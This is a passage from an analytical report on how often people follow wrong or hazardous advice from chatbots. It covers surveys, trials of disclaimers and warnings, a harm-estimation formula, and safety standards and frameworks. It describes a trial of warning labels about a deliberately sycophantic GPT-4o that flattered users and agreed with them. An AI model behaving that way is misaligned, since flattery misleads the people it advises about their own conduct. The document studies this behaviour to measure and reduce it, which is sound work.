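KFF's figures are the largest but the least informative about whether people follow advice. Many people use a chatbot to look up a condition or understand a test result, which may not call for an appointment. Only a little over half of those who used AI for physical health wanted help deciding whether to see a doctor. Cost also keeps people from seeing doctors. Among all of KFF's AI health users, 19% said a major reason they asked an AI was that they couldn't afford a provider. The samples are also small, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points for physical health and 8 for mental health.

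The 14% and 21% figures are more useful because these respondents attributed their decision to the AI. The figures may differ because of the wording or the period covered, since the American question asked about the past 30 days and the British one seems to have had no such limit. The two countries also have very different health systems.

However, both figures are percentages of everyone who asked about health, not just those advised to stay at home, so they don't show how often people follow that advice. If a chatbot had given it to only a third of the American users, for instance, 14% of all users would be 42% of those who received it.

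The British survey's figures can't be used for this calculation. In that survey, 20% of users said the AI had not encouraged them to seek a professional opinion, and dividing 21% by 20% gives a rate above 100%. Frequent users may have been thinking of different occasions when they answered the two questions. Some people may also have decided against seeing a doctor even though the chatbot recommended it.

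Many of these decisions were probably harmless. In the UK, 39% of people who asked a chatbot about their health did so partly because they were unsure whether the problem was serious enough for a GP, and often it would not have been. The surveys did not include checks on what was wrong with people or what happened to them, so their results do not distinguish those who followed good advice to stay at home with a cold from those who ignored an emergency.

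The projected totals should also be read with caution. West Health estimates that about 14 million Americans skipped a visit because of AI, but it reports that about 66 million adults have used AI for health at all, and 14% of 66 million is only about 9 million.

The exact number is uncertain but probably growing. In May 2026, a larger KFF poll found that 29% of American adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Of these regular users, 69% were confident they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true, compared with 51% of people who used one occasionally or never. Regular users may have become better at judging it with practice, but they may also trust chatbots more.

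These surveys are all about health. Sharma and colleagues found that people also let Claude make financial decisions for them, but did not measure how often this cost them money.

One of Gallup's questions comes close to asking about hazardous instructions. Among recent users, 11% said that an AI had given them health information or advice they believed was unsafe. This figure leaves out anyone who received dangerous advice without recognising it, and it may include some who mistook good advice for bad. Still, the question identifies a group of people who received advice that looked dangerous to them, which incident reports do not. Asking whether they had acted on it would measure how often people follow such advice outside the laboratory.

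## Trials of warnings, training and feedback

A warning can reduce how often people follow wrong advice by helping them recognise it, or by making them follow less advice of every kind. The second effect can be dangerous, because people may not get help when an AI system correctly advises it. A trial of a safeguard should therefore include both right and wrong advice and measure how much of each people follow, but several trials have included only wrong advice.

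### A spoken disclaimer and a garbled question

The group behind the experiment with Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant later tested two safeguards. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (2021), Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary had 32 people each read out four questions about medicines to simulated voice assistants, which a researcher controlled. All the answers were harmful for the person described in the question. One question was about a person with asthma who took a blood thinner and wanted something for a headache. The assistant listed painkillers including aspirin, which can cause dangerous bleeding in people on blood thinners.

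Each assistant repeated the question before answering it, but sometimes garbled it. Someone who asked whether ginseng was safe with the blood thinner Coumadin might hear that they were "calling to check in Cumberland". In half of the 128 trials, the answer ended with a disclaimer that the information was not a substitute for a doctor's advice. Participants then said what they would do, so all the results are stated intentions.

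Participants chose to follow the harmful advice in 54 of the 128 trials (42%), to look for more information in 43, to contact a health professional in 23 and to do nothing in eight. They chose to contact a professional in 19 of the 64 trials with a disclaimer and in four of the 64 without one.

This difference is large, but Bickmore and colleagues do not report how often people followed the advice with and without the disclaimer, so we can't tell whether fewer people followed it. If participants would otherwise have followed the advice in all 15 of the extra trials in which they chose to consult a professional, the disclaimer cut the rate of following the advice from about 54% to about 30%. If they would otherwise have looked for more information, the disclaimer may not have changed that rate. Participants who heard a disclaimer were also slightly surer that they would do whatever they had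 chosen (6.64 compared with 6.38 on a seven-point scale). That would be worrying if it was also true of those who had chosen to follow the harmful advice.

Participants followed the advice less often after a garbled repetition of the question (21 of 64 trials, 33%) than after a correct one (33 of 64, 52%). The paper reports a chi-squared value of 3.1 and a P value of .04, which match only if the test was one-sided, meaning it looked for a change in a single direction. The usual two-sided test would give a P value of about .08 for the same chi-squared value. A simple two-sided test on the published counts gives about .03, but it ignores the fact that each person supplied four of the trials. The effect is probably real, but the evidence for it is modest.

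Every assistant repeated the question, either correctly or in garbled form, so the garbled version may have discouraged people from following the advice, or the correct version may have encouraged them. Participants took a correct repetition as proof that the assistant had listened. When asked which assistant they would use again, 25 of 32 picked one that had repeated their question correctly, although its advice was just as harmful. A garbled repetition would presumably discourage people from following good advice too, but the trial included no good advice.

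### Why disclaimers reassure some people

In interviews afterwards, most participants saw the disclaimer as a reminder not to follow the advice automatically. Some also took it as a sign of quality, including one who liked it because "real companies always have a disclaimer". Bickmore and colleagues report that it matched what people expected from medical websites and fitness devices. People who have seen the same disclaimer on many respectable products may take it as evidence that this one is respectable too.

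Other participants thought the disclaimer stated the obvious or was there to protect the company from lawsuits. One found the advice more credible without it.

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, describes a similar reaction in an exploratory survey of 52 people, some of whom thought that a disclaimer showed the AI was honest about its limits. The survey is weak evidence, partly because it relied on participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how much the disclaimer on each passage had affected their opinion. The average rating was between 3.23 and 3.40 for passages with a disclaimer, depending on where it appeared, and 3.12 for passages without one. People evidently find it hard to judge how a warning has affected them, so measuring what they do is better.

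### Reminders, highlighted words and withheld answers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three safeguards with both right and wrong advice. The 400 participants answered two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. They earned a small bonus for correct answers.

One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. A second group saw highlighting on words the model had assigned a low probability. A third saw an argument that supported one answer without naming it. The rates below include only cases where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer.

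| Safeguard | Followed wrong advice | Followed right advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 66% |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 71% |
| Highlighted words | 38% | 52% |
| No stated answer | 37% | 58% |

The reminder did best overall because it made people less likely to follow wrong advice without making them less likely to follow right advice. The other two safeguards reduced how often people followed wrong advice by more, but they also seem to have made people follow right advice less often, though this could be due to chance.

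This trade-off can do more harm than good. Suppose the advice is wrong on ten of every 100 occasions when it contradicts a user. Based on the table, highlighting would stop about two people from following wrong advice and about 13 from following right advice. It would be worthwhile only if following wrong advice did at least about seven times as much harm as ignoring right advice, as it might for a question about mixing medicines.

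The reminder's good result may not be reliable. Its effect on how people responded to wrong advice was of borderline statistical significance, and Bo and colleagues made 36 comparisons across the experiment, so one or two would probably reach significance by chance. In a second task, participants estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. The reminder lowered the share who fully adopted an unhelpful estimate from 32% to 21%, but the share who fully adopted a helpful one also fell, from 47% to 39%. The second fall was not statistically significant, but there was no clear sign that the reminder helped people tell helpful estimates from unhelpful ones.

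Highlighting is also limited because a low-probability word is not necessarily false. A model may assign a word low probability only because a harmless synonym would fit equally well, and it may assign high probability to the name of the wrong drug.

### Warnings about a particular answer

A reminder that appears with every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared general information about an AI's accuracy with information about each prediction. Participants judged whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year, with help from an AI that was right about 32 of them. One group saw only the AI's predictions, and a second first learned that it was right 80% of the time. A third also saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, and a fourth saw how accurate it had been for similar people.

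The researchers chose the eight wrong predictions so that four had suitably low confidence and accuracy figures and four had misleadingly high ones. The rates below are calculated from their statistical models for a 37-year-old who got eight of ten practice questions right.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong, low figure | AI wrong, high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 93% | 61% | 85% |
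| Note that the AI is 80% accurate | 95% | 69% | 88% |
| Confidence in this prediction | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| Accuracy for similar people | 97% | 47% | 91% |

The general note did not make people less likely to follow wrong predictions. If anything, those who had read it followed them slightly more often, perhaps because 80% sounded good. The figures for individual predictions helped when they were low, and they made people more willing to follow correct predictions. But when a wrong prediction had a high figure, people followed it more often than they would have with no figure.

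Whether people follow less wrong advice from such a system therefore depends on how many of its errors it can flag. On these estimates, showing the AI's confidence makes people about 12 percentage points less likely to follow wrong advice when the error is flagged, and about nine points more likely when it isn't. People would follow more wrong advice overall if the system flagged fewer than about 43% of its errors. Behzad and colleagues set the flagged share at half, but a real system could flag a much smaller share of the plausible mistakes that people are worst at spotting.

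In June 2026, Qazi and colleagues posted a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, that gave doctors both kinds of information. Seventy-two physicians, all trained in AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also received a "nudge" (a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to choose), which consisted of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation.

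According to the trial's registration, the researchers planned to set the lights by having three language models each rate their confidence in the recommendation. A red light meant the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was higher but under 100%, and green meant all three gave ratings of 100%. Even a green light came with a standard safety warning.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the nudge helped only on the three flawed cases, the improvement on those cases was about 15 points. This is among the better results for any safeguard, but the score does not measure how often physicians followed the advice. It also combines sound and flawed recommendations, so it does not show whether physicians became more reluctant to accept sound ones.

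The trial cannot separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the lights, though Behzad's results suggest that the lights accounted for most of the combined effect. The lights may also be less effective outside the trial. Researchers had planted the errors in otherwise competent recommendations, which probably made them easier for other models to detect. If several models have learned the same mistake, all three could have high confidence and the light would be green.

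### Naming the fault or the danger

A warning can also describe how a system tends to go wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users. Their 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had told to treat the user's behaviour as justified. A control group saw no banner above the chat. Other groups saw a banner that identified the chatbot as an AI, one that warned it might agree with users even when they were wrong, or one that added that this could damage their relationships and well-being.

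The plain AI label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two specific warnings lowered trust in the chatbot slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither clearly changed how strongly participants believed they had been in the right, or whether they intended to apologise or make amends.

The results do not rule out a small benefit. Before the trial, the researchers chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth detecting, and the confidence intervals for the specific warnings include reductions of about 0.2 in how right people felt. A large effect is very unlikely, however. The trial is another case in which people's trust changed more than their decisions. Every participant had a flattering chatbot, so the trial could not test how the warnings would affect the influence of good advice.

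Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that flattery sways others while doubting that it sways them. The warnings also did not change how understood and cared for participants felt, and the chatbot's influence may come partly from that feeling.

None of these trials compared a general disclaimer with a warning that named a physical danger, such as bleeding. Such a warning would probably work best for advice that is safe for most people but dangerous for a few. For example, if the headache answer in Bickmore's trial had warned against taking the painkillers with a blood thinner, the person could have checked their own prescription. A reminder that the assistant is not a doctor would not have told them what to check. But somebody has to know about the danger to write the warning, and if the advice is wrong for everyone, they should correct it instead.

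### Answering first, training and feedback

Some designers ask people to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. This should give them something to defend and make a disagreement easier to notice. Bo and colleagues required this step of everyone, including the group without a safeguard, so their trial could not measure how much it helped. They suspect that experiments without it produce artificially high rates of overreliance. The best evidence for the step comes from the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, in which more physicians deferred completely to the AI when they saw its answer before giving their own.

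Having people answer before they see the AI's advice is not enough to stop them from following wrong advice. In the group without a safeguard, people who had first chosen a different answer switched to the wrong advice 56% of the time. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues also answered first, and many of them switched too. Answering first also takes time, and someone with an unfamiliar symptom may have no first answer to give.

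Training has not worked well so far. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Puppart and Aru, in which a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce overreliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. People who learn from a general lesson or disclaimer that chatbots make mistakes still do not know which answers are wrong.

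In Jones's third experiment, feedback helped students resist a consistently bad adviser, but not a good adviser's first mistake. Feedback is also hard to provide outside an experiment. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice about a rash may never find out whether the advice was right or the rash would have cleared up anyway.

### Why warnings fade

People stop noticing a message they have seen many times. Several participants in Bickmore's trial predicted that they would stop taking the disclaimer seriously if it came with every answer. Bickmore and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who knew a product well paid less attention to its warnings. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing their reminder after seeing it many times, and think it may suit new or occasional users best.

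The trials were too short to test this. Bickmore's participants heard the disclaimer twice in an hour, Bo's saw the reminder on four questions, and Ibrahim's had one conversation. A regular user might see the same notice thousands of times a year, so the measured effects are probably close to the largest these warnings can produce.

False alarms make the problem worse. If one in 100 of a chatbot's medical answers is hazardous and every answer carries a disclaimer, 99 of every 100 disclaimers accompany an answer that was safe to follow. Someone who habitually ignores them will usually be right to, but will also ignore the one on the hazardous answer. A more selective warning might appear on 10% of answers and catch 80% of the hazardous ones. An answer with that warning would have an 8% chance of being hazardous instead of 1%, which is a much better reason to stop and check. But 92% of the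 warnings would still be false alarms, and people might come to trust any answer without one.

Vague wording adds to the effect, because a notice that an answer "may be inaccurate" does not tell the reader what could happen or what to check. Lin and colleagues made a similar complaint about the blanket warnings in navigation devices. Participants also often followed the advice in the studies by Luettgau and colleagues and by Lyell and colleagues, although both teams cautioned everyone. Neither study had a comparison group that received no caution, so we can't tell from them how much the caution helped.

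One way to make warnings rarer is to give them only to people who seem not to be checking the AI's answers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people using a chatbot that gave them false information. Those who relied on it too much tended to skip the task description and copy whole passages, while more careful users read the task first and edited what they pasted. Software could look for these habits and warn people who show them, but Liu and colleagues have not tested whether such a warning would change what people do. Some participants also hesitated over a false answer, asked the chatbot about it and then accepted it, so a prompt to ask further questions would not be enough for everyone.

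### The decline of disclaimers

Chatbots have largely stopped including medical disclaimers in their answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if it made clear that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

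| Year of the models' release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

These averages make the trend look smoother than it is. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of the 2024 average comes from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, so many other models had nearly stopped giving them by then. Among the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers at all.

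The paper also reports that the rate of disclaimers in answers to questions about medical images fell from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the second figure does not match the paper's own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image. A simple average over the four models is about 10%.

Disclaimers were never common in answers about medicines and emergencies, where a wrong answer could do the most immediate harm. Across all years and models, they appeared in 2.5% of answers about the safety of medicines and their interactions and 4.8% of those about emergencies. In 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about medicines.

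These figures exclude suggestions to see a doctor, which may be more useful than reminders that the chatbot is not one. The researchers also tested the models through the interface that software developers use, so they would have missed any permanent notice on a chatbot's website. Their tests ended in April 2025, and AI companies have since released newer versions of all four of that year's models.

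Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou recommend that every medical answer carry a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the question. Adapting the disclaimer is probably more valuable than putting the old one back on every answer, which would mostly remind people of something they already know. If someone asks about two medicines, for example, the system could name the interaction and tell them to call a pharmacist before taking either.

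## From following rates to limits on acceptable risk

A developer deciding whether to release a system needs to estimate how many people its mistakes will hurt. That estimate depends partly on how often people follow wrong advice. Measured rates differ widely because researchers tested different people on different kinds of error. The table gives the rates and the conditions of each study.

| Study and situation | Followed | Action or stated intention | Obviousness of the error | Stakes | Sample |
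|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinette: robot pointed to a dark, blocked room | 33% of people | Action | Visible | Simulated fire | 6 people |
| Skitka: prompts contradicted accurate gauges | 65% of prompts | Action | Visible on checking | Simulated flight | 40 students |
| Lyell: false alarms about safe medicines | 64% of cases | Action | Visible on checking | Fictional patients | 120 medical students |
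| Chanda: AI contradicted a right answer | 35% of decisions | Action (quiz answer) | Mostly hidden | None | 46 physicians, 48 decisions |
| Shaw and Nave: tempting wrong answers to puzzles | 80% of consultations | Action (quiz answer) | Hidden | None | 238 people with access |
| Bo: wrong answers to law school test questions | 56% of disagreements | Action (quiz answer) | Hidden | Small bonus | 400 people in four groups |
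| Jones and colleagues: chatbot argued against a confident right answer | 21% to 67% of people | Action (quiz answer) | Partly visible | None | 203 students |
| Jones and colleagues: same, but a bare statement without discussion | 6% to 25% of people | Action (quiz answer) | Partly visible | None | 217 students |
| Lit: bad security advice | 80% of people, at least once | Action | Mixed | Someone else's laptop | 15 people |
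| Bickmore and colleagues: harmful advice about medicines | 42% of trials | Stated intention | Hidden from most people | Imagined illness | 32 people, 128 trials |

The table omits some prominent figures. All 26 people followed a robot at Georgia Tech, but they were heading for a real exit. Luettgau and colleagues reported their 75.6% figure for advice that was mostly sound. The mammogram study and the trial with physicians in Pakistan measured accuracy, which gives only a rough estimate of how many people followed the advice.

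A cautious range for how often people follow advice with hidden errors is 35% to 80%. The lower figure comes from physicians who had already given the right answer, and the higher one from people who had chosen to ask a chatbot about a puzzle. Someone asking about an unfamiliar medicine doesn't already have the right answer, so their rate may be in the upper half of the range. Real danger probably makes people more careful, which would lower the rate. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the rate fell from 80% to 58% when people earned money for correct answers and learned whether they were right.

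When people could have found the error by checking, following rates range from about 25% to 65%. The lowest rate comes from ordinary medical practice, where clinicians accepted about a quarter of the false diagnoses that software made from heart tracings.

When people can see an error without checking, the data suggest, at best, that they follow such advice roughly 5% to 35% of the time. Chanda's physicians gave up a right answer in two of 25 decisions (8%) when no source seemed to support the AI. Students who knew that their adviser had been wrong four times in a row followed it 21% of the time, and two of six people went into the dark room. Only the dark room involved any apparent danger, and six people are far too few for a percentage. There is no usable rate for absurd instructions that threaten a person's own life.

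With general warnings, people still seem to follow advice containing hidden errors between 30% and 65% of the time. Bo's reminder to verify lowered the rate by about a fifth, from 56% to 44%. The disclaimer that Bickmore and colleagues tested may have lowered it to about 30%, or may have had no effect. Jones and colleagues told all their participants that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. Between 38% and 67% of the confident students still gave up a right answer, except in the group that had seen the adviser proved wrong every time.

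Nobody has measured the effect of a warning that names a specific physical danger, or of any warning that people have seen every day for months. The experiments also provide no following rate for children, people with dementia or people in a mental health crisis.

### One million conversations

The expected number of people seriously harmed is

H = N × p × f × s

where N is the number of conversations, p is the chance that a conversation contains a hazardous instruction, f is the following rate, and s is the chance that following the instruction causes serious harm.

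In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, a filter blocked potentially harmful replies to 0.96% of participants. At that rate, one million similar conversations without a filter would expose about 9,600 people to such replies. If 42% of them followed the advice, as in the trial by Bickmore and colleagues, that would be about 4,000 people. If only 10% did, it would be about 960.

The 0.96% is based on only 22 conversations. The uncertainty from that small count alone means the number of people who act could be anywhere from about 2,500 to 5,900.

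None of the experiments measured s, because their safeguards prevented real harm. If one act in 100 caused serious harm, the million conversations would seriously harm about 40 people at the higher following rate and about 10 at the lower one. The 1% is only an illustration, since the true figure would be much higher for advice to stop taking epilepsy medicine than for advice to drink more coffee.

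The same formula can turn a risk threshold into a limit on hazardous replies. Suppose a regulator would accept one serious injury per million conversations, and that s is again 1%. With a following rate of 42%, no more than about one conversation in 4,200 could contain a hazardous instruction, which is one-fortieth of the rate in the trial before filtering. The limit would be one in 1,000 if only 10% of people followed the advice, and one in 10,000 if everyone did.

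Because the formula multiplies its terms, halving any one of them halves the expected harm. A warning that cut the following rate from 42% to 21% would reduce the 4,000 acts to about 2,000. Improving the model so that it exposed 4,800 people instead of 9,600 would have the same effect if the following rate stayed at 42%.

Reducing the number of harmful replies is still better than adding a warning that has the same effect on this calculation, because the warning would also appear in the roughly 990,000 conversations with no harmful reply. If it led 1% of those people to disregard sound advice, that would be about 9,900 people, compared with the 2,000 it stopped from acting on bad advice. Many of them would lose little, but some might ignore advice to go to hospital.

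### Weak points in the calculation

The two measured inputs come from different people doing different things. The 0.96% comes from UK adults who talked to GPT-4o about their own lives. The 42% comes from 32 mostly college-educated people who said what they would do after reading scripted questions about medicines to simulated voice assistants in 2020. The garbled repetitions and disclaimers in that trial may have lowered the 42% figure.

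The studies also differed in what counted as a harmful reply. In the medicines trial, clinicians had judged all the advice harmful for the person described. Luettgau and colleagues rated replies from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (severely harmful) and set their filter to flag anything above 1. Some of the 22 conversations may therefore have contained much milder advice. People might follow such advice more readily, but it would injure fewer of them.

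Some of the 4,000 people would have done the same thing without the chatbot, so the system adds less harm than the formula suggests. The size of the difference is unknown because every participant in the medicines trial received advice.

Multiplying averages also assumes that the factors are independent. For example, 9,600 hazardous replies might be split evenly between hidden errors, which 60% of people follow, and visible errors, which 5% follow. Half of the replies cause serious harm in 20% of the people who follow them, and the other half in 1%. Multiplying the 9,600 replies by the average rates, 32.5% and 10.5%, gives about 330 serious harms. But the true number is about 580 if the hidden errors are the more dangerous half, and about 77 if the visible errors are. The averages are the same in both cases, so measuring them more precisely would not remove the difference.

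There is little evidence on how these factors relate in practice. Luettgau and colleagues found no correlation between harmful replies and either the seriousness of the person's problem (r = 0.01) or the stakes of the advice (r = 0.03). This result is mildly reassuring, but the study had so few harmful replies that it could easily have missed a real link. It also could not test whether people follow the most dangerous replies more or less often, because the filter blocked those replies before anyone saw them.

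Improvements to the model may also change how often people follow its hazardous replies. If developers halved the rate of hazardous replies mainly by removing the absurd ones, and the following rate for the rest rose from 42% to 60%, the number of acts would fall from about 4,000 to 2,900. A developer who tested only the model would expect it to fall to about 2,000.

### When a low rate is still too high

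People probably follow absurd instructions much less often than plausible ones, but even a low rate can lead to many injuries when a system is widely used. Luettgau and colleagues cite an estimate of 800 million users worldwide for GPT-4o at the time of their study. If a chatbot with a billion users gave one in 100,000 of them an absurd and dangerous instruction in a year, 10,000 people would receive one. If 1% of them obeyed, that would be 100 people.

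If 300 people received a hazardous instruction and nobody obeyed, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate of obedience in similar people was below about 1%. Showing that the rate was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 people. The best available test of a visibly bad instruction had only six participants, and two of them obeyed.

Even a large experiment could miss the people most at risk. A confused driver on a railway track and a man with cognitive impairment travelling to meet a chatbot are unlikely to volunteer for a study, and researchers would be right to exclude them. Researchers could therefore find that no healthy students follow an instruction that some members of the public would obey.

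In other cases, one person's compliance is enough to cause harm, so the total number who comply hardly matters. An attacker who uses a chatbot to persuade employees to open a port in the company's firewall may need only one to comply. If each of *n* people complies independently with probability *f*, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 100 employees, that chance is 63% if *f* is 1% and more than 99% if *f* is 5%.

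When the robot asked students to let it into a locked dormitory, three of the 16 people who met it alone (19%) did so. At that rate, a robot that asked ten people in turn would have an 87% chance of getting inside. The robot asked for a favour instead of giving advice, but the same calculation applies to advice. A risk threshold based on the average user would therefore be far too lenient for systems that guard something shared, such as a building, a network or a laboratory.

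### What existing rules require

Medical-device makers follow ISO 14971, an international standard that defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The standard's guidance divides that probability into the chance that a hazardous situation arises and the chance that it leads to harm. A following rate would normally belong to the first part, because hazardous advice exposes people to danger only if someone follows it. Manufacturers must consider foreseeable misuse, but they set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the standard gives no figure for how many users may follow a wrong recommendation.

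The standard does rank the ways of reducing risk. Manufacturers should first make the design itself safer, then add protective measures, and only then rely on information such as warnings. An annex to a 2012 European edition went further, interpreting the law of the time as forbidding manufacturers to count information given to users as an additional reduction in risk. A later edition has replaced that one. These rules apply to a chatbot only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and makers of general chatbots usually deny that intention.

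Car safety comes closest to setting a number. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, rates each hazard for severity, exposure (how often the situation occurs) and controllability (how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm). Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) note in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that the four controllability classes assume an attentive driver. An annex to the standard gives percentages for three of the classes.

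| Class | Who can usually avoid the harm | Equivalent limit on following, if following always led to harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | People in general | No figure |
| C1 | At least 99% of drivers or others involved | 1% |
| C2 | At least 90% | 10% |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | No limit |

The last column is an analogy, not part of the standard. By that analogy, nearly every rate measured for wrong advice falls into the worst class. The 8% rate among physicians who saw no supporting source would barely qualify for C2, but it is based on only 25 decisions, so the true rate could be as high as 26%.

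The controllability class can decide whether a carmaker has to take special precautions. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the required safety level depends on the sum of the three ratings when none of them is zero. In *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a report for the US road-safety agency, Van Eikema Hommes (2016) gives the example of adaptive cruise control on a curved exit ramp, where the radar may stop detecting the car in front and the driver may hit it. The hazard has the highest severity (3), but the situation is fairly rare (2) and the standard's examples suggest that the driver can easily take over (0 or 1). The sum is at most 6, so the hazard requires no special safety measures. With a controllability rating of 3, the sum would be 8 and the hazard would fall into the second of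 four safety levels.

Van Eikema Hommes asks what evidence shows that drivers can take over so easily, since aviation has many examples of people failing to share control safely with automation. She acknowledges that this hazard might still receive a stricter rating, because the final rating depends on the worst driving situation.

These percentages are hard to verify by testing. The standard accepts 20 valid tests in which the driver always avoids harm as evidence for the 90% class, but that result shows with 95% confidence only that at least about 85% of drivers would succeed. Showing 99% with the same confidence would take about 300 drivers with no failures.

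The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias but sets no limit on it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, particularly when a system gives recommendations for human decisions. Awareness may not achieve much, since training did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from planted errors. The article also leaves a gap because it concerns overseers, such as a hospital's staff. Someone asking a general chatbot about a headache at home has no overseer, and the chatbot probably does not count as high-risk.

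### Developers' own frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that describe when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. The category closest to hazardous advice is harmful manipulation, which is much narrower than the problem of people relying on a model's unintended errors.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes an exploratory level for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, where severe harm could reasonably result. It does not specify what share of people would have to change their behaviour. When assessing the remaining risk of a release, Google may consider how widely it will deploy the model and whether other companies already offer similar capabilities. The first factor corresponds to N in the formula. The second could allow each company to treat its own contribution as small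 even if the combined harm were large.

Google DeepMind (2026) has run experiments that could supply some of the missing numbers. The researchers randomly assign people to a chatbot or a comparison without AI, then measure their attitudes and behaviour. They assess how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds, which correspond roughly to p and f. The framework does not yet set a limit based on either measure.

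OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the company's main safety framework and into its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, includes harmful manipulation. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories of risk, but calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and defines no levels for it. The company argues that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for influence campaigns, which leave traces online, but less convincing for bad medical advice, because the company usually cannot see what the user does.

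Under the same framework, systemic risks include those in which a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Hazardous advice could kill more than 50 people without meeting that description, because the deaths would occur in different homes on different days. The framework does not specify whether thousands of people following the same wrong answer would count as one incident.

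Vague risk limits are common across the AI industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Google has since updated its framework, but the new version still relies on such words.

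Of these standards, laws and frameworks, only the car standard gives percentages for how people will act, and those are for drivers avoiding a crash. None sets a number for how many users may follow bad advice.

### Should user judgment count as a safeguard?

The best reason to count user judgment is that people do reject bad advice. In most of the trials with harmful advice about medicines, the person chose to do something else. A regulator who assumed that everyone obeys would overstate the harm and might keep a useful system off the market, or push its maker to refuse so many questions that people turned to worse sources. Counting user judgment also gives developers a reason to measure it. If regulators fixed the following rate at 100%, a company that helped people notice errors would get no credit for it.

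Car safety offers a precedent, as it has long taken into account what drivers can do to avoid harm. Google similarly cites "social defenses" against manipulation as one reason not to recommend costlier security for its models.

However, Van Eikema Hommes argues that analysts should not lower a risk rating using probabilities they have not measured. Without valid data, the most conservative assumption is a probability of 100%, which leaves severity as the only measure of risk. She points out that controllability data require extensive tests with people, and that the results for one design may not apply to the next. Engineers also often have to rate the risk before it is settled how users will interact with the product. The problem is worse for chatbots, because developers replace their models every few months.

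The users differ too. A controllability rating assumes an average driver with standard training who is fit to drive. Anyone can ask a chatbot about their medicine without training, and people may be more likely to ask when they are ill, frightened or alone. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* notes that self-driving cars will generally fall into the worst controllability class because the person inside may be unable to take over. A chatbot user who cannot recognise a medical error is in much the same position.

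A further objection is that the developer partly controls the following rate. A short conversation persuaded far more people than a bare statement in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, and a record of correct answers made confident students more likely to accept the chatbot's first mistake. Unlike most safeguards, users' scepticism can weaken as the product improves. If a company lowered its risk estimate to account for that scepticism and then made the chatbot warmer, more fluent and more reliable, the unchanged estimate could become too low.

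How much this disagreement matters depends on the kind of error. If people follow hidden errors 42% of the time, assuming 100% makes the estimated harm 2.4 times as high. That is a modest overestimate for a cautious assumption, since p and s are at least as uncertain. If people follow visible errors 5% of the time, the same assumption makes the estimate 20 times too high, which could decide whether a product is released. The case for counting user judgment is therefore strongest for visible errors, although the measurements for these errors are also the least reliable.

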